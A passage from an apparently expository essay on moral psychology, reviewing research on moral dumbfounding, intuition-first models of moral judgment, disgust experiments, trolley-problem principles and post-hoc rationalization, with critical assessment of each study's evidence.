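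McHugh and colleagues then compared different rules for deciding who had a reason. Their first revised rule excluded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and written it down unprompted. Their second rule added a test of consistency. If people condemn Julie and Mark because two people shouldn't do something that may cause harm, the researchers argued, they should also condemn boxing and contact sports such as rugby. The table shows how many of the people who remained under each rule said they couldn't think of a reason.

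| Who remains in the analysis | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| People who endorse neither harm nor the norm as a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Everyone except those who endorse a reason and also wrote it down | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| As above, but harm counts as a reason only if applied consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

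The two teams' results are closer than their conclusions. In the largest study, nine of the 502 people surveyed (1.8%) count as dumbfounded under Royzman's rule, which is about the rate he found. The comparison is rough, because Royzman counted people who still disapproved after an interview, while McHugh counted answers to an on-screen question. But it suggests that the teams disagree mainly about whom to exclude.

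McHugh and colleagues have a good argument against relying on endorsement to identify why people disapprove of an act. In the third study, 125 people said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, yet 66 of them endorsed harm or the norm as a reason. If people can endorse a reason and still approve of the act, then endorsing it doesn't show that it is why others disapprove.

The new rules have problems too, because they still rely on the reasons people state. People can be moved by a consideration they fail to write down, or give a reason that had nothing to do with their judgment, as some shoppers in the stocking study probably did. An unprompted reason is still better evidence than one picked from a list.

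The sports test is harder to defend, because in practice it mostly stops harm from counting as a reason. Only one of the 111 people in the second study consistently applied the supposed principle, but that may be because hardly anyone holds it. Boxers and rugby players accept a risk of injury within rules that everyone knows, so someone who worries about what incest does to a family has no obvious reason to object to those sports. McHugh and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

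They also criticize how Royzman reduced his count from four people to one. Four out of 53 is significantly more than none, while one out of 53 is not, and the count fell only after an interviewer pointed out people's inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers. Royzman blamed dumbfounding on social pressure, but his own interviews pressured people to be consistent. This criticism is fair for the two people who changed their answers, but less persuasive for the man who said he had never disapproved, since he was correcting a misunderstanding of his verdict.

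### Cognitive load and other samples

The rate of dumbfounding varies a good deal with the method. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found different rates in interviews and computer tasks. In two computer-based studies, 20% and 16% of participants admitted to having no reason for their judgment, or 32% and 24% when unsupported declarations were included. The researchers had predicted lower rates for these studies. A person alone at a screen has less reason to give in to an experimenter, but can also click through without thinking, a possibility that the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* raise about the online studies.

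Another objection in the same notes is that Royzman left out the comparison with Heinz. The original prediction was that people would be dumbfounded more often by Julie and Mark than by Heinz, and a study that uses only one of the stories can't test it. The comparison does show that a persistent interviewer isn't enough to make people say they can't explain their judgments, since the experimenter argued about Heinz too. But the experimenter couldn't claim that Heinz's choice was harmless, because Heinz must either steal or risk his wife's death. The experimenter could try to rule out harm only in the other stories, so Royzman could also expect people to be dumbfounded more often by Julie and Mark than by Heinz.

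Another approach is to add cognitive load, a second task that takes up attention, such as holding something in memory while answering questions. If finding a reason takes effort and reaching a verdict doesn't, load should leave people with the same verdicts but fewer reasons. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a study of 1,686 people, with predictions registered in advance. Under load, fewer people gave reasons and more were dumbfounded, but their judgments didn't change.

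In an earlier thesis, McHugh reported four experiments on cognitive load and three on other ways of influencing dumbfounding, and judged the evidence from all seven to be weak. *Moral Dumbfounding* points out that even the 2023 study found no clear effect in either direction for Julie and Mark in particular, possibly because it had too few participants to detect one. Load could also interfere with remembering or expressing a reason that had already shaped the verdict. The 2023 result therefore supports the claim that people can keep a verdict without producing a reason, but it doesn't show that they reached the verdict without one.

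McHugh and other colleagues have also found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and North Africa and the Middle East. The story about eating human flesh produced the most dumbfounding in the Chinese sample. In the other two, the most came from a trolley dilemma, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one person's life. The trolley result doesn't fit the usual explanation well, because people who disapprove have an obvious reason available, which is that killing someone does harm. Either people can fail to produce even an obvious reason, or the measure partly reflects something else, such as uncertainty about a hard question or impatience with the survey.

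### What the verdict was tracking

Suppose an interviewer tells Maria that Ana never learned of Daniel's lie and had a lovely evening. Maria still thinks the lie was wrong, because lies like that put trust at risk. The interviewer insists that no trust was lost this time, and Maria can't think of anything to add. If Royzman is right, most people who seem dumbfounded are like Maria, in that their judgment is based on a real consideration that the interviewer has made awkward to mention.

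If McHugh is right, a minority of people condemn the act and have no such consideration to support their judgment, or at least none they can produce. That is a problem for the view that people reach every moral verdict by reasoning from principles they can state. If anything, these people are unusually attached to the verdict, since they keep it after losing the argument, so their failure to give a reason isn't evidence that they don't really think the act is wrong.

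The test of correction is whether a verdict changes when the person *accepts* a counter-argument. Most of Royzman's students never accepted that the act was harmless, so the fact that their verdicts survived every objection doesn't show that they fail the test. The best cases are the three students who did accept this, had said that harmless acts aren't wrong, and personally disapproved anyway. When an interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, one gave up her verdict, one gave up her principle and one kept both. Three people are too few to show how verdicts generally respond to argument, but they show that a verdict like this can change.

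None of this shows a conflict between people's verdicts and their inner evaluations. On Haidt's account, people feel a flash of revulsion at what Julie and Mark did and say it was wrong, so the verdict expresses the reaction. On Royzman's account, people also say it was wrong, but because they expect harm or see a broken rule. Some of Royzman's students may have condemned the act without much nausea, but nausea is not the same as judging something bad, and none of these experiments separately tested people's fast evaluations to see whether they differed from the stated verdicts.

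## Intuition-first models, and principles people follow but cannot state

Haidt saw the students who couldn't defend their verdict on Julie and Mark as evidence for a general theory. At the time, most research on moral judgment followed the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people to talk through dilemmas such as Heinz's and believed they reached their verdicts by conscious reasoning. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued instead that the verdict usually comes first, quickly and without effort, and that people reason mainly to defend it.

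It is hard to tell from interviews whether a moral judgment came before or after the beliefs and feelings that seem to explain it. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb found in 1991 that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who thought it begins later generally didn't. They concluded that beliefs about the facts shape moral judgments. Haidt replied that a gut feeling that abortion is bad could just as easily lead someone to believe that life begins at conception. His own evidence has a similar weakness. He and two colleagues found that people's verdicts on offensive but harmless acts were more closely related to whether they said watching would bother them than to whether they thought anyone was harmed. But people might already condemn an act and, for that reason, say it would bother them.

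### Three accounts of intuition

Haidt's theory, the social intuitionist model, has six links. Suppose Maria has just overheard Daniel's lie:

1. Intuitive judgment: the judgment that Daniel did wrong simply appears in her mind.
2. Post hoc reasoning: she looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she tells Ana her arguments. If they work, Haidt thinks, it is mostly because they set off a new intuition in Ana, and not because of their logic.
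4. Social persuasion: Ana may come to disapprove just because her friend does, whatever the arguments.
5. Reasoned judgment: occasionally, Maria might reason her way to a judgment that overrides her first intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare.
6. Private reflection: if Maria imagines herself in Daniel's place, she may have a second intuition that competes with the first.

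The first four links are the core of the model. Even in these links, reasoning can change moral judgments, though mostly other people's. Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative to Kohlberg's view, not as an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment.

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that suddenly appears in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, without the person being aware of any steps that led to it. He counts intuition as a kind of cognition, so he isn't simply contrasting emotion with thought. On this definition, Maria's verdict usually just puts her intuition into words. The exception is the fifth link. If Maria argues herself into excusing Daniel but the lie still feels wrong to her, she has what Haidt calls a dual attitude, in which she keeps the intuition while expressing a different judgment.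 Haidt also suspects that pressing people for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes, so interviews that do this may not measure people's real moral beliefs. This is a reason to distrust verdicts people give after long questioning, but not their immediate ones.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, argues that moral judgments depend on two competing kinds of mental process. Automatic processes produce an emotional reaction against doing certain kinds of harm, while slower, controlled processes allow people to work out which option does the least harm overall. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene support this dual-process account with brain-imaging research and an experiment in which a second mental task selectively interfered with least-harm judgments. Greene's early work tied the emotional reaction to "personal" harms, such as shoving someone, as opposed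 to throwing a switch that kills them.

The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgment to grammar. English speakers can hear that "a red big bus" is wrong, though few could state the rule it breaks. Similarly, Mikhail thinks that people unconsciously work out who caused a harm and who intended it, then apply rules that produce a moral intuition. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which Mikhail co-wrote, allows that emotions may also help to produce intuitions, perhaps at a different stage.

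These accounts suggest different experiments. If feelings drive verdicts, changing only how someone feels should change their verdict. If unconscious rules about cause and intention drive them, altering the causal structure of the act should change the verdict, even when the new version is no more upsetting.

### Adding disgust

Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tried the first approach in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*. They hypnotized 64 highly suggestible people and told them that they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, but wouldn't remember being told. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the others. Participants then read stories about six acts, including shoplifting, sex between second cousins and a man eating his dead dog, and rated how wrong and how disgusting each act was. Each story had two versions with the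 same meaning, one containing "take" and the other "often". For example, a congressman either "will take bribes" from the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed" by it.

The researchers analyzed only the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, these participants rated the wrongness of the acts at an average of 73.9 when the story contained their trigger word and 64.7 when it didn't. In a second experiment, which analyzed 63 of 94 people, the averages were closer, at 73.4 and 69.6. The difference was statistically significant on only one of the researchers' two tests.

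The second experiment added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, chooses discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. People rated the wrongness of his conduct 2.7 out of 100 when the story didn't contain their trigger word and 14.0 when it did. One participant wrote that "It just seems like he's up to something," and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob." These are unusually clear cases of post-hoc rationalization, because the researchers knew where the bad feeling came from and the participants didn't. Still, a rating of 14 is close to "not at all morally wrong," so the disgust mostly failed to make people judge an innocent act as wrong.

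The effect on real transgressions was also modest compared with the existing condemnation. In the first experiment, participants rated the acts 64.7 without the trigger word, and the flash of disgust added about nine points. Wheatley and Haidt checked whether the disgust was just putting people in a bad mood, and found that participants' views on unrelated matters, such as indoor shopping malls, didn't change significantly. But they didn't test other unpleasant feelings, such as anger or sadness, and acknowledged that these might have worked as well as disgust.

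Larger bodies of evidence offer less support for the idea. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers induced disgust before or during a moral judgment task. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones), the estimate fell to −0.01. They consider even 0.11 an upper bound, because many of the studies had flaws that could have produced an effect by other means.

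Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have the strongest effect in that analysis, but one of the best-known taste experiments failed to replicate. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and concluded that the bitter drink made moral judgments harsher. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* describes how many laboratories then repeated the experiment. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the replication as a failure. Some of the effects went in the opposite direction from the original, none was clearly different from zero, and the data favored no effect.

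There is better evidence that easily disgusted people make harsher moral judgments. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of .23 between sensitivity to disgust and moral condemnation. But this correlation concerns a lasting disposition, and Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against assuming that a passing feeling works the same way. The correlation may also have little to do with morality. In the four studies of *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, sensitivity to many other feelings predicted moral judgments too, and sensitivity to disgust also predicted judgments of imprudence, competence and beauty. A general tendency to react strongly would fail the specificity test, because it would affect judgments of Daniel's lie and Ana's jacket alike.

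So disgust that has nothing to do with an act probably has little effect on people's verdicts about it. This counts against the strongest claims about emotion but not against Haidt's first link, since none of these experiments removed the feelings people had about the act itself. Maria's distaste at Daniel's lie may affect her verdict much more than a bitter drink would. The failures are also mildly reassuring about people's verdicts. If unrelated disgust could easily change what people condemn, we would have a strong reason to distrust their verdicts, since almost nobody would defend a verdict on the ground that their drink tasted bad.

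### Intuitions that have learned something

Even if a fast evaluation causes Maria's verdict, that evaluation might owe a good deal to reasoning she did earlier. Pizarro and Bloom made this reply to Haidt in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003), arguing that people can shape their later intuitions by reasoning about how to see a situation and by choosing what to expose themselves to. For example, someone might decide after months of argument that eating meat is wrong, and a few years later feel an immediate dislike of the smell of steak. An experimenter who studied only the later reaction would conclude that the feeling came before the reasoning.

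In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, Railton (2014) emphasized experience more than argument. He described the emotional system as one that learns, forming expectations about what is risky or valuable and revising them when experience contradicts them. A driver who slows down because something about the road feels wrong may be responding to real signs of danger that she can't list. On this view, someone who feels uneasy about Julie and Mark could be picking up on a real risk, even if an interviewer can easily win the argument.

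Haidt could accept much of this, since he agrees that conversation and imagining another person's position can produce new intuitions. The disagreement is more about how often private reasoning matters, and a half-hour experiment isn't a good way to find out, because it would miss the effects of reasoning a person did ten years earlier. If Pizarro, Bloom and Railton are right, fast evaluations may do better on the correction test than they first appear to. For example, Maria might accept Daniel's argument today and find some months later that similar lies no longer bother her.

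### Evan, Jeff, Frank and Dennis

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser criticized both Kohlberg's followers and Haidt for failing to connect people's verdicts properly with their explanations. Kohlberg's followers assumed that people judge by the principles they cite. Haidt asked people why incest is wrong, but the principle behind their verdicts might simply be that incest is wrong. Cushman and colleagues wanted to establish which principle fitted people's verdicts before testing whether people could state it.

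They did this by writing pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In four of the stories, a moving boxcar threatens five people on the tracks, and the protagonist can save them at the cost of one man's life:

- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, so that hitting him slows it down.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop a man from dropping off the footbridge, but he lets him fall, and hitting him slows the boxcar down.
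- Frank pushes a man off the footbridge with the same result.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track. As a side effect, the lever drops a man in front of it there.

Evan causes harm by acting, while Jeff allows it by not acting. If people judge Evan more harshly, they are following the *action principle*, that harm caused by action is worse than equal harm caused by omission. Comparing Frank, who touches his victim, with Evan, who doesn't, tests the *contact principle*, that causing harm through physical contact is worse than causing it without contact. Evan and Dennis both pull levers, but only Evan needs the boxcar to hit the man. If people judge Evan more harshly than Dennis, they are following the *intention principle*, that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.

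The researchers tested 18 pairs of this kind, six for each principle, with some stories used in more than one pair. The analysis included 332 website visitors, who rated each protagonist's conduct on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction. In the remaining pair, which tested the contact principle, the difference was also in the predicted direction but could easily have been due to chance. The differences were often small, and in five of the six intention pairs they averaged half a point or less.

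The researchers then showed participants up to five pairs of stories that they had judged as the principles predicted. They presented each pair side by side, reminded participants which story they had found more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference. They discarded 65 of the 591 justifications because the participant had misunderstood something or written nonsense. They counted a justification as sufficient if it gave a factual difference between the two stories as the basis of the judgments and that difference could account for them. The difference didn't have to be the one in the principle they were testing, but in 95% of the sufficient justifications it was.

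The table shows how the remaining 526 justifications turned out. A justification could fall into more than one category.

| What the participant did | Action pairs | Contact pairs | Intention pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient justification | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that didn't fit the verdicts | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
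| Denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Claimed to have made a mistake, or assumed facts that weren't in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could explain why they judged Evan more harshly than Jeff, but fewer than a third of the justifications for the intention pairs were sufficient. Some people said they must have clicked the wrong button. Others assumed the victim wouldn't really be hurt, even when this contradicted the story.

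If people had really clicked the wrong button, they should have done so about equally often whichever principle a pair was testing. Cushman and colleagues found that these alternative explanations followed 9% of judgments of intention and contact pairs, compared with 5% for action pairs. They concluded that people made up at least some of them because they couldn't explain their verdicts. The contrasts between the three principles remained after the researchers controlled for how differently people had rated the cases. They checked this because people might find smaller differences harder to explain, and the intention pairs might have involved smaller ones.

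### Principles that people can state but don't accept

The contact principle is an intermediate case. People could usually identify it, but some didn't think it should matter. One participant suspected that pulling a line had only seemed more passive than pushing a man, and wrote, "that view is hard to justify now."

Cushman and colleagues found people less willing to endorse the contact principle than the action principle, but this unwillingness was far from general. Sixty percent of the contact justifications gave a sufficient basis for the verdicts, while 13% denied a moral difference and 32% appealed to a mistake or to added facts. A substantial minority seem to have disowned a distinction that their verdicts had followed.

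Those people's verdicts do worse on the sorting test, which is based on how someone classifies cases *on reflection*. If a participant condemns Frank more than Evan and then decides that touching the victim is irrelevant, her original verdicts no longer match her considered view. By comparing the cases, she learned something about her judgment that she was able to reject. It isn't clear whether she would then have judged another pair differently, because she wasn't given one.

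The action principle seems to be the best case for conscious reasoning, since people could both state it and defend it, but they might have worked it out only when asked. Cushman and Greene report a brain-imaging study, unpublished at the time, of a part of the prefrontal cortex that is active when people deliberately apply abstract rules. People showed more activity there the more they condemned harmful omissions. If people excused omissions by applying a rule, the ones who excused them most should have shown the most activity. Deliberate thought apparently helped people treat an omission as seriously as an action, and the more lenient verdict needed less of it. Activity in one brain region is indirect evidence about what someone is thinking. But if this interpretation is right, a person can give a reason that fits her verdicts without having used it to reach them.

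The justifications are limited evidence. One author coded them with a colleague who knew the research, and another author settled disagreements, so the coders weren't independent of the project. They agreed well on which justifications were sufficient. After correcting for chance, they agreed poorly on which ones gave a principle that didn't fit the verdicts, so that row of the table is weak evidence. The participants were volunteers, and a quarter had some formal education in moral philosophy, which would probably have made the principles *easier* to state.

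### The man on the side track

The following year, Hauser and colleagues published a closer study of the intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. About 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking, responded to the dilemmas. Of those who judged the relevant case first, 89% said Denise may turn a runaway train away from five people and toward one, but only 11% said Frank may shove a man in front of it to save five. The cases differ in more than intention, though, because Frank also touches his victim and exposes him to a new threat.

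The researchers designed a second pair to remove those differences. Ned can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where it will hit a heavy man and slow down enough for the five to escape. Oscar can throw the same kind of switch, but a heavy object on his side track will slow the train, and a man is standing in front of the object. Oscar's plan would still work without the man, but Ned's wouldn't. Fifty-six percent of people said Ned may throw the switch, and 72% said Oscar may. The researchers also divided people by gender, age, religion, education and exposure to moral philosophy, and found the same pattern in every group large enough to test.

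This result is hard to explain with a purely emotional account based on personal harm, since both men act in the same impersonal way. It supports Mikhail's idea that people are sensitive to the causal and intentional structure of an act. But the approval rates differ by 16 percentage points, and a majority approved of each man's action.

People were again bad at explaining their judgments. The researchers asked 597 people who had approved of Denise and condemned Frank to justify the contrast. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions to the story, and judged 30% of the rest sufficient. People who had read some moral philosophy did better than those who hadn't, but only 41% of their answers were sufficient.

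The evidence on Ned and Oscar is much thinner. When people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, so the researchers contacted people who had seen just one case and asked them about the other, on average about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 approved of Oscar and condemned Ned. The researchers excluded 45 of their explanations for being blank or adding assumptions. Of the remaining 23, three were sufficient. Hauser and colleagues put the true rate of sufficient explanations between 2% and 34%. The exclusions may also have removed some people who had a real reason for their verdicts, such as a belief that someone walking on train tracks has accepted a risk.

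The paper also gives the 5.8% too little attention. Hauser and colleagues presume that people gave matching answers because the stories looked so similar. But many people may have decided, once they saw the cases together, that the difference didn't matter. If so, double effect would be a pattern in people's first verdicts that some of them would abandon on reflection. The answers of the 68 people who responded differently months apart can't settle this, because some may have changed their minds.

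The 2007 study shouldn't count as an independent replication of the 2006 one, since the teams overlapped and recruited through the same website. The other principles have some further support. Cushman and Greene cite a 2009 study they both worked on that also found people sensitive to direct physical force, and mention several earlier experiments on omissions by Jonathan Baron and others.

### Whether there is a hidden rule

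Cushman and colleagues use "principle" to mean a single factor that consistently changes people's judgments. They make no claim about the mental process that produces this pattern, so they do not conclude that people have an unconscious rule that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect.

Cushman and Greene suggest a simpler explanation than a set of specialized moral rules. If John rolls a ball toward 12 bowling pins and Jane lets a ball roll toward them, people tend to see John as more of a cause of the pins falling, and as having intended it more, even though nothing immoral has happened. If people think the same way when the ball is rolling toward a child, they will judge John more harshly than Jane even if their only moral rule is that it's wrong to cause harm intentionally. Cushman and Greene support this with evidence that the distinction between actions and omissions affects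 judgments about punishment more than judgments about wrongness. Their explanation predicts this difference, because other research had found that judgments about punishment depend more on who caused the harm than judgments about wrongness do.

If they are right, it is less surprising that people struggle to state the principle. To put her pattern of verdicts into words, a person has to use her explicit ideas about causation, which may not match the ones that produced the verdicts. For example, one common idea is that a person causes a death if it wouldn't have happened without what he did. But if Frank wins a shooting competition, so the loser can't afford to go home and save his choking aunt, hardly anyone would say that Frank caused her death.

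### What the verdicts contained

Both studies of trolley-style cases relied entirely on what people said. The researchers used response times only to exclude people who answered too fast to have read the stories properly, and they didn't measure feelings. They found the intention principle by comparing verdicts, and most participants couldn't have stated it. Asking only for principles and reasons would have missed a distinction that people were drawing, so the verdicts clearly revealed more about the moral concept than stated principles did. The verdicts also did fairly well on projection, because the same factor changed people's judgments in stories about boxcars, boats and fires.

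This doesn't favor verdicts over whatever produces them. On Mikhail's account, the verdict is useful because it expresses the output of an unconscious process, and we might learn more from observing that process directly if we could. But the process he describes is sensitive to the difference between a means and a side effect, which makes it very different from a flash of disgust. A psychologist who measured only whether people reacted well or badly to "Ned" and "Oscar" would have trouble telling which feature of the stories caused the reaction.

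Moral judgments can also depend on factors that nobody would defend, such as the order in which cases are presented. Cushman and Greene describe an experiment in which about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy judged two cases, in one order or the other. One was like Frank's, in which someone uses a victim's body to save five people, and the other was like Denise's. Those who saw the Frank-like case first were more likely to judge the two equally bad. The philosophers could all state the doctrine of double effect, but when asked at the end of the test, they were about 30% more likely to accept it if the Denise-like case had come first. The effect was just as strong among ethicists with doctorates.

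## Post-hoc rationalization and its effect on later judgment

The philosophers in that experiment gave their verdicts first and their views on double effect afterwards, and some seem to have settled on whichever view fitted their verdicts. This is post-hoc rationalization, which means constructing, after a judgment or act, reasons that would have justified it. A reason constructed this way may not explain at all why the person made that judgment, but it can still affect their next one.

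### Justifying and explaining

Rationalization is easy to confuse with confabulation. Jefferson (2018) argues in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* that people confabulate mainly to explain what they did and rationalize mainly to justify it.

Jefferson describes someone who walks past a beggar in the freezing rain, then sees a friend stop and give him money. This person might admit that they were cold and didn't want to dig out their wallet, but add that not giving was right anyway because the beggar would have spent the money on drugs. This is rationalization without confabulation, since the person defends the act but is honest about the motive. Jefferson also imagines a case of confabulation without rationalization, in which someone refuses to lend a friend money for a business and, in a self-critical mood, blames envy, when they were only worried about their own finances. Their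 explanation is false, but it doesn't excuse the refusal.

The two coincide when the person who passed the beggar sincerely says, "I didn't give him money *because* he'd have spent it on drugs," although the thought came only later. Jefferson thinks this is the more common case, since few people are comfortable saying that they did the right thing by accident.

On this account, a rationalization can be a good justification. If Maria says, "I was angry with Daniel about the rent, but he did betray Ana's trust," she is telling the truth about her motive and may also be right about his lie.

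### Principles that fit the verdict

People often defend a verdict by appealing to a general principle, which makes the verdict look like more than a personal preference. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people choose the principle to suit the verdict. They used dilemmas that set consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong depending on how good their results are, against the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results.

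In one study, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half read that the man was called Tyrone Payton and the people in the bus belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The others read that he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the bus carried the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected students to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. Students rated whether the sacrifice was justified and moral, and how much they agreed with general statements, including one that we should never violate core principles like not killing the innocent. Politically liberal students gave more consequentialist answers when Chip was the victim. More conservative students gave similar answers in both versions.

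Since the names also changed who was saved, the researchers gave another 176 people a dilemma about an overloaded lifeboat in which only the name of the injured man differed, and found the same pattern. When they asked some of these participants whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, 92% said no. In a separate survey of 238 students, 87% said a victim's race shouldn't count in such decisions, and 87% said the same about nationality.

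Conservatives were just as flexible on another subject. Among 144 students who read about a military attack in Iraq that would foreseeably kill civilians, conservatives gave more consequentialist answers when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. This comparison is harder to interpret because the attackers changed along with the victims, and someone who thought the American cause was just could judge the two attacks differently without being inconsistent.

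In a final experiment, researchers tried to induce the political leaning. Ninety-two students unscrambled sentences containing words about either patriotism or multiculturalism before reading about an attack. When the victims were Iraqi, the patriotism group scored 4.17 out of 7 for consequentialism and the multiculturalism group scored 3.59. The groups did not differ reliably when the victims were American. The overall result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

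In all these studies, the researchers combined people's verdicts on the case and their ratings of general principles into a single score. The answers were closely related, but we can't tell from the main results how much the ratings of principles changed on their own. Liberal students might have changed their minds mostly about Chip and Tyrone, and only a little about whether it is ever right to sacrifice an innocent person.

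Uhlmann and colleagues also asked 38 students to judge both trolley cases, one after the other. Liberals who began with Tyrone were more reluctant to approve of the sacrifice than those who began with Chip, and then gave almost the same answers about the other man. Across all the students, scores for the two cases correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 gave both cases the same score. Every student said that race shouldn't matter. So the first victim's race apparently influenced liberal students' first judgment, which they then applied to a man of another race.

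The study was small, and the students had an obvious reason to be consistent when the second story was nearly a copy of the first. The reported statistics also suggest that the analysis treated each student's two answers as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

People may adjust their factual beliefs as well as their principles. The research blog of the Cultural Cognition Project describes experiments by Liu and Ditto on trolley dilemmas and stem cell research, in which people fitted their beliefs about an act's consequences to their view of whether it was right in itself. This adds to the suspicion that some students expected Julie and Mark to come to harm because they already disapproved of what the two had done.

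### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that philosophers' acceptance of double effect depended on which case they saw first. They compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and people outside academia. The cases concerned double effect, the difference between actions and omissions, and moral luck, the idea that a person can deserve more blame because of an outcome they didn't control. The order of the cases affected verdicts about equally in all three groups.

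The order of the cases probably affects whether people endorse double effect by changing their verdicts, which they then choose a principle to match. People who first consider diverting a trolley usually approve, but they still condemn pushing a man in front of one. They can then use double effect to justify judging the cases differently. Mihailov (2023) notes that people who consider the push first find diverting the trolley less acceptable than they otherwise would. They therefore have less use for a principle that separates the cases. But the order might also have influenced the choice of principle directly, for example by making the difference between the cases more noticeable.

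Some philosophers had hoped that training would protect them from such effects. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this as the expertise defense, which holds that experiments on laypeople don't show that experts' intuitions are unreliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made this defense harder to maintain. They required some participants to wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce order effects. Order effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew the trolley problem, had a stable opinion about it or were experts on it.

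This complicates the sorting test, since two people who start with the same views might reach different considered verdicts just because they saw the cases in a different order. But a short delay in a survey is a weak form of reflection, and years of argument with colleagues might do more to reduce the effect of order.

### A useful fiction

So far, rationalization looks like a way to defend conclusions already reached. Cushman (2020) argued in *Rationalization is rational* that it also has a more useful function.

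When people reason about what to do, they start with beliefs and desires and work out which action would best satisfy those desires. When they rationalize, they instead start with something they have already done, invent beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and often adopt them. At first glance, this seems like a bad way to learn. If you want cookies, believe they are in the kitchen and wander into the living room by mistake, you shouldn't conclude that the cookies are in the living room.

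People act from reasoning and sometimes by mistake, but they also act from instinct, habit and social norms. Cushman thinks these last three influences are mostly useful, because natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped them. An act can therefore reflect information that the person doesn't yet hold as a belief.

One of his examples comes from Fiji, where a taboo forbids women to eat certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of the forbidden species contain toxins that are especially risky for fetuses and infants, but the women have no precise knowledge of this and mostly just follow the norm. For one of them, rationalization might work like this:

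1. She turns down a fish because women in her position don't eat it.
2. She wonders why she turned it down, and looks for beliefs and desires that would have made this sensible.
3. Of the explanations that would work, she favors the one that fits best with what she already knows about fish and babies.
4. She adopts the belief that the fish is dangerous to infants.
5. She uses this belief in new situations. She doesn't feed the fish to her baby or to a sick relative, although the taboo only told her what to eat herself.

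Cushman describes the third step as an approximation of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The left side is the probability that someone has certain desires and beliefs, given what they did. It is proportional to the probability that a rational person with those desires and beliefs would act that way, multiplied by how plausible the desires and beliefs were to begin with. If a woman recoils from a snake, the belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her reaction as well as the belief that snakes bite, but the first is much less plausible to begin with. Cushman doesn't claim that people do this calculation, since simpler mental processes could give roughly the same result.

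If the woman in Fiji says she turned down the fish because it is dangerous, she is wrong about her motive, since she was following a norm. Cushman calls her explanation a useful fiction because the belief she gets from it is usually true, although the taboo also covers some related species that are harmless.

Cushman's theory is mainly about actions, but he connects it to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people revise their verdicts on cases and their general principles until the two agree. If Railton is right that intuitions reflect what people have learned, then one way for people to find out what they have learned is to look for a principle that would justify an intuitive verdict. For instance, someone who judges Evan more harshly than Dennis might realize that she objects to using people as a means.

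However, the theory implies only that rationalization tends to help people survive and reproduce. Cushman leaves it to philosophers to decide whether this is the kind of improvement they want. A norm of distrusting outsiders might once have served a group well, but someone who rationalized it would end up with a bad moral principle.

### Reputation and habits

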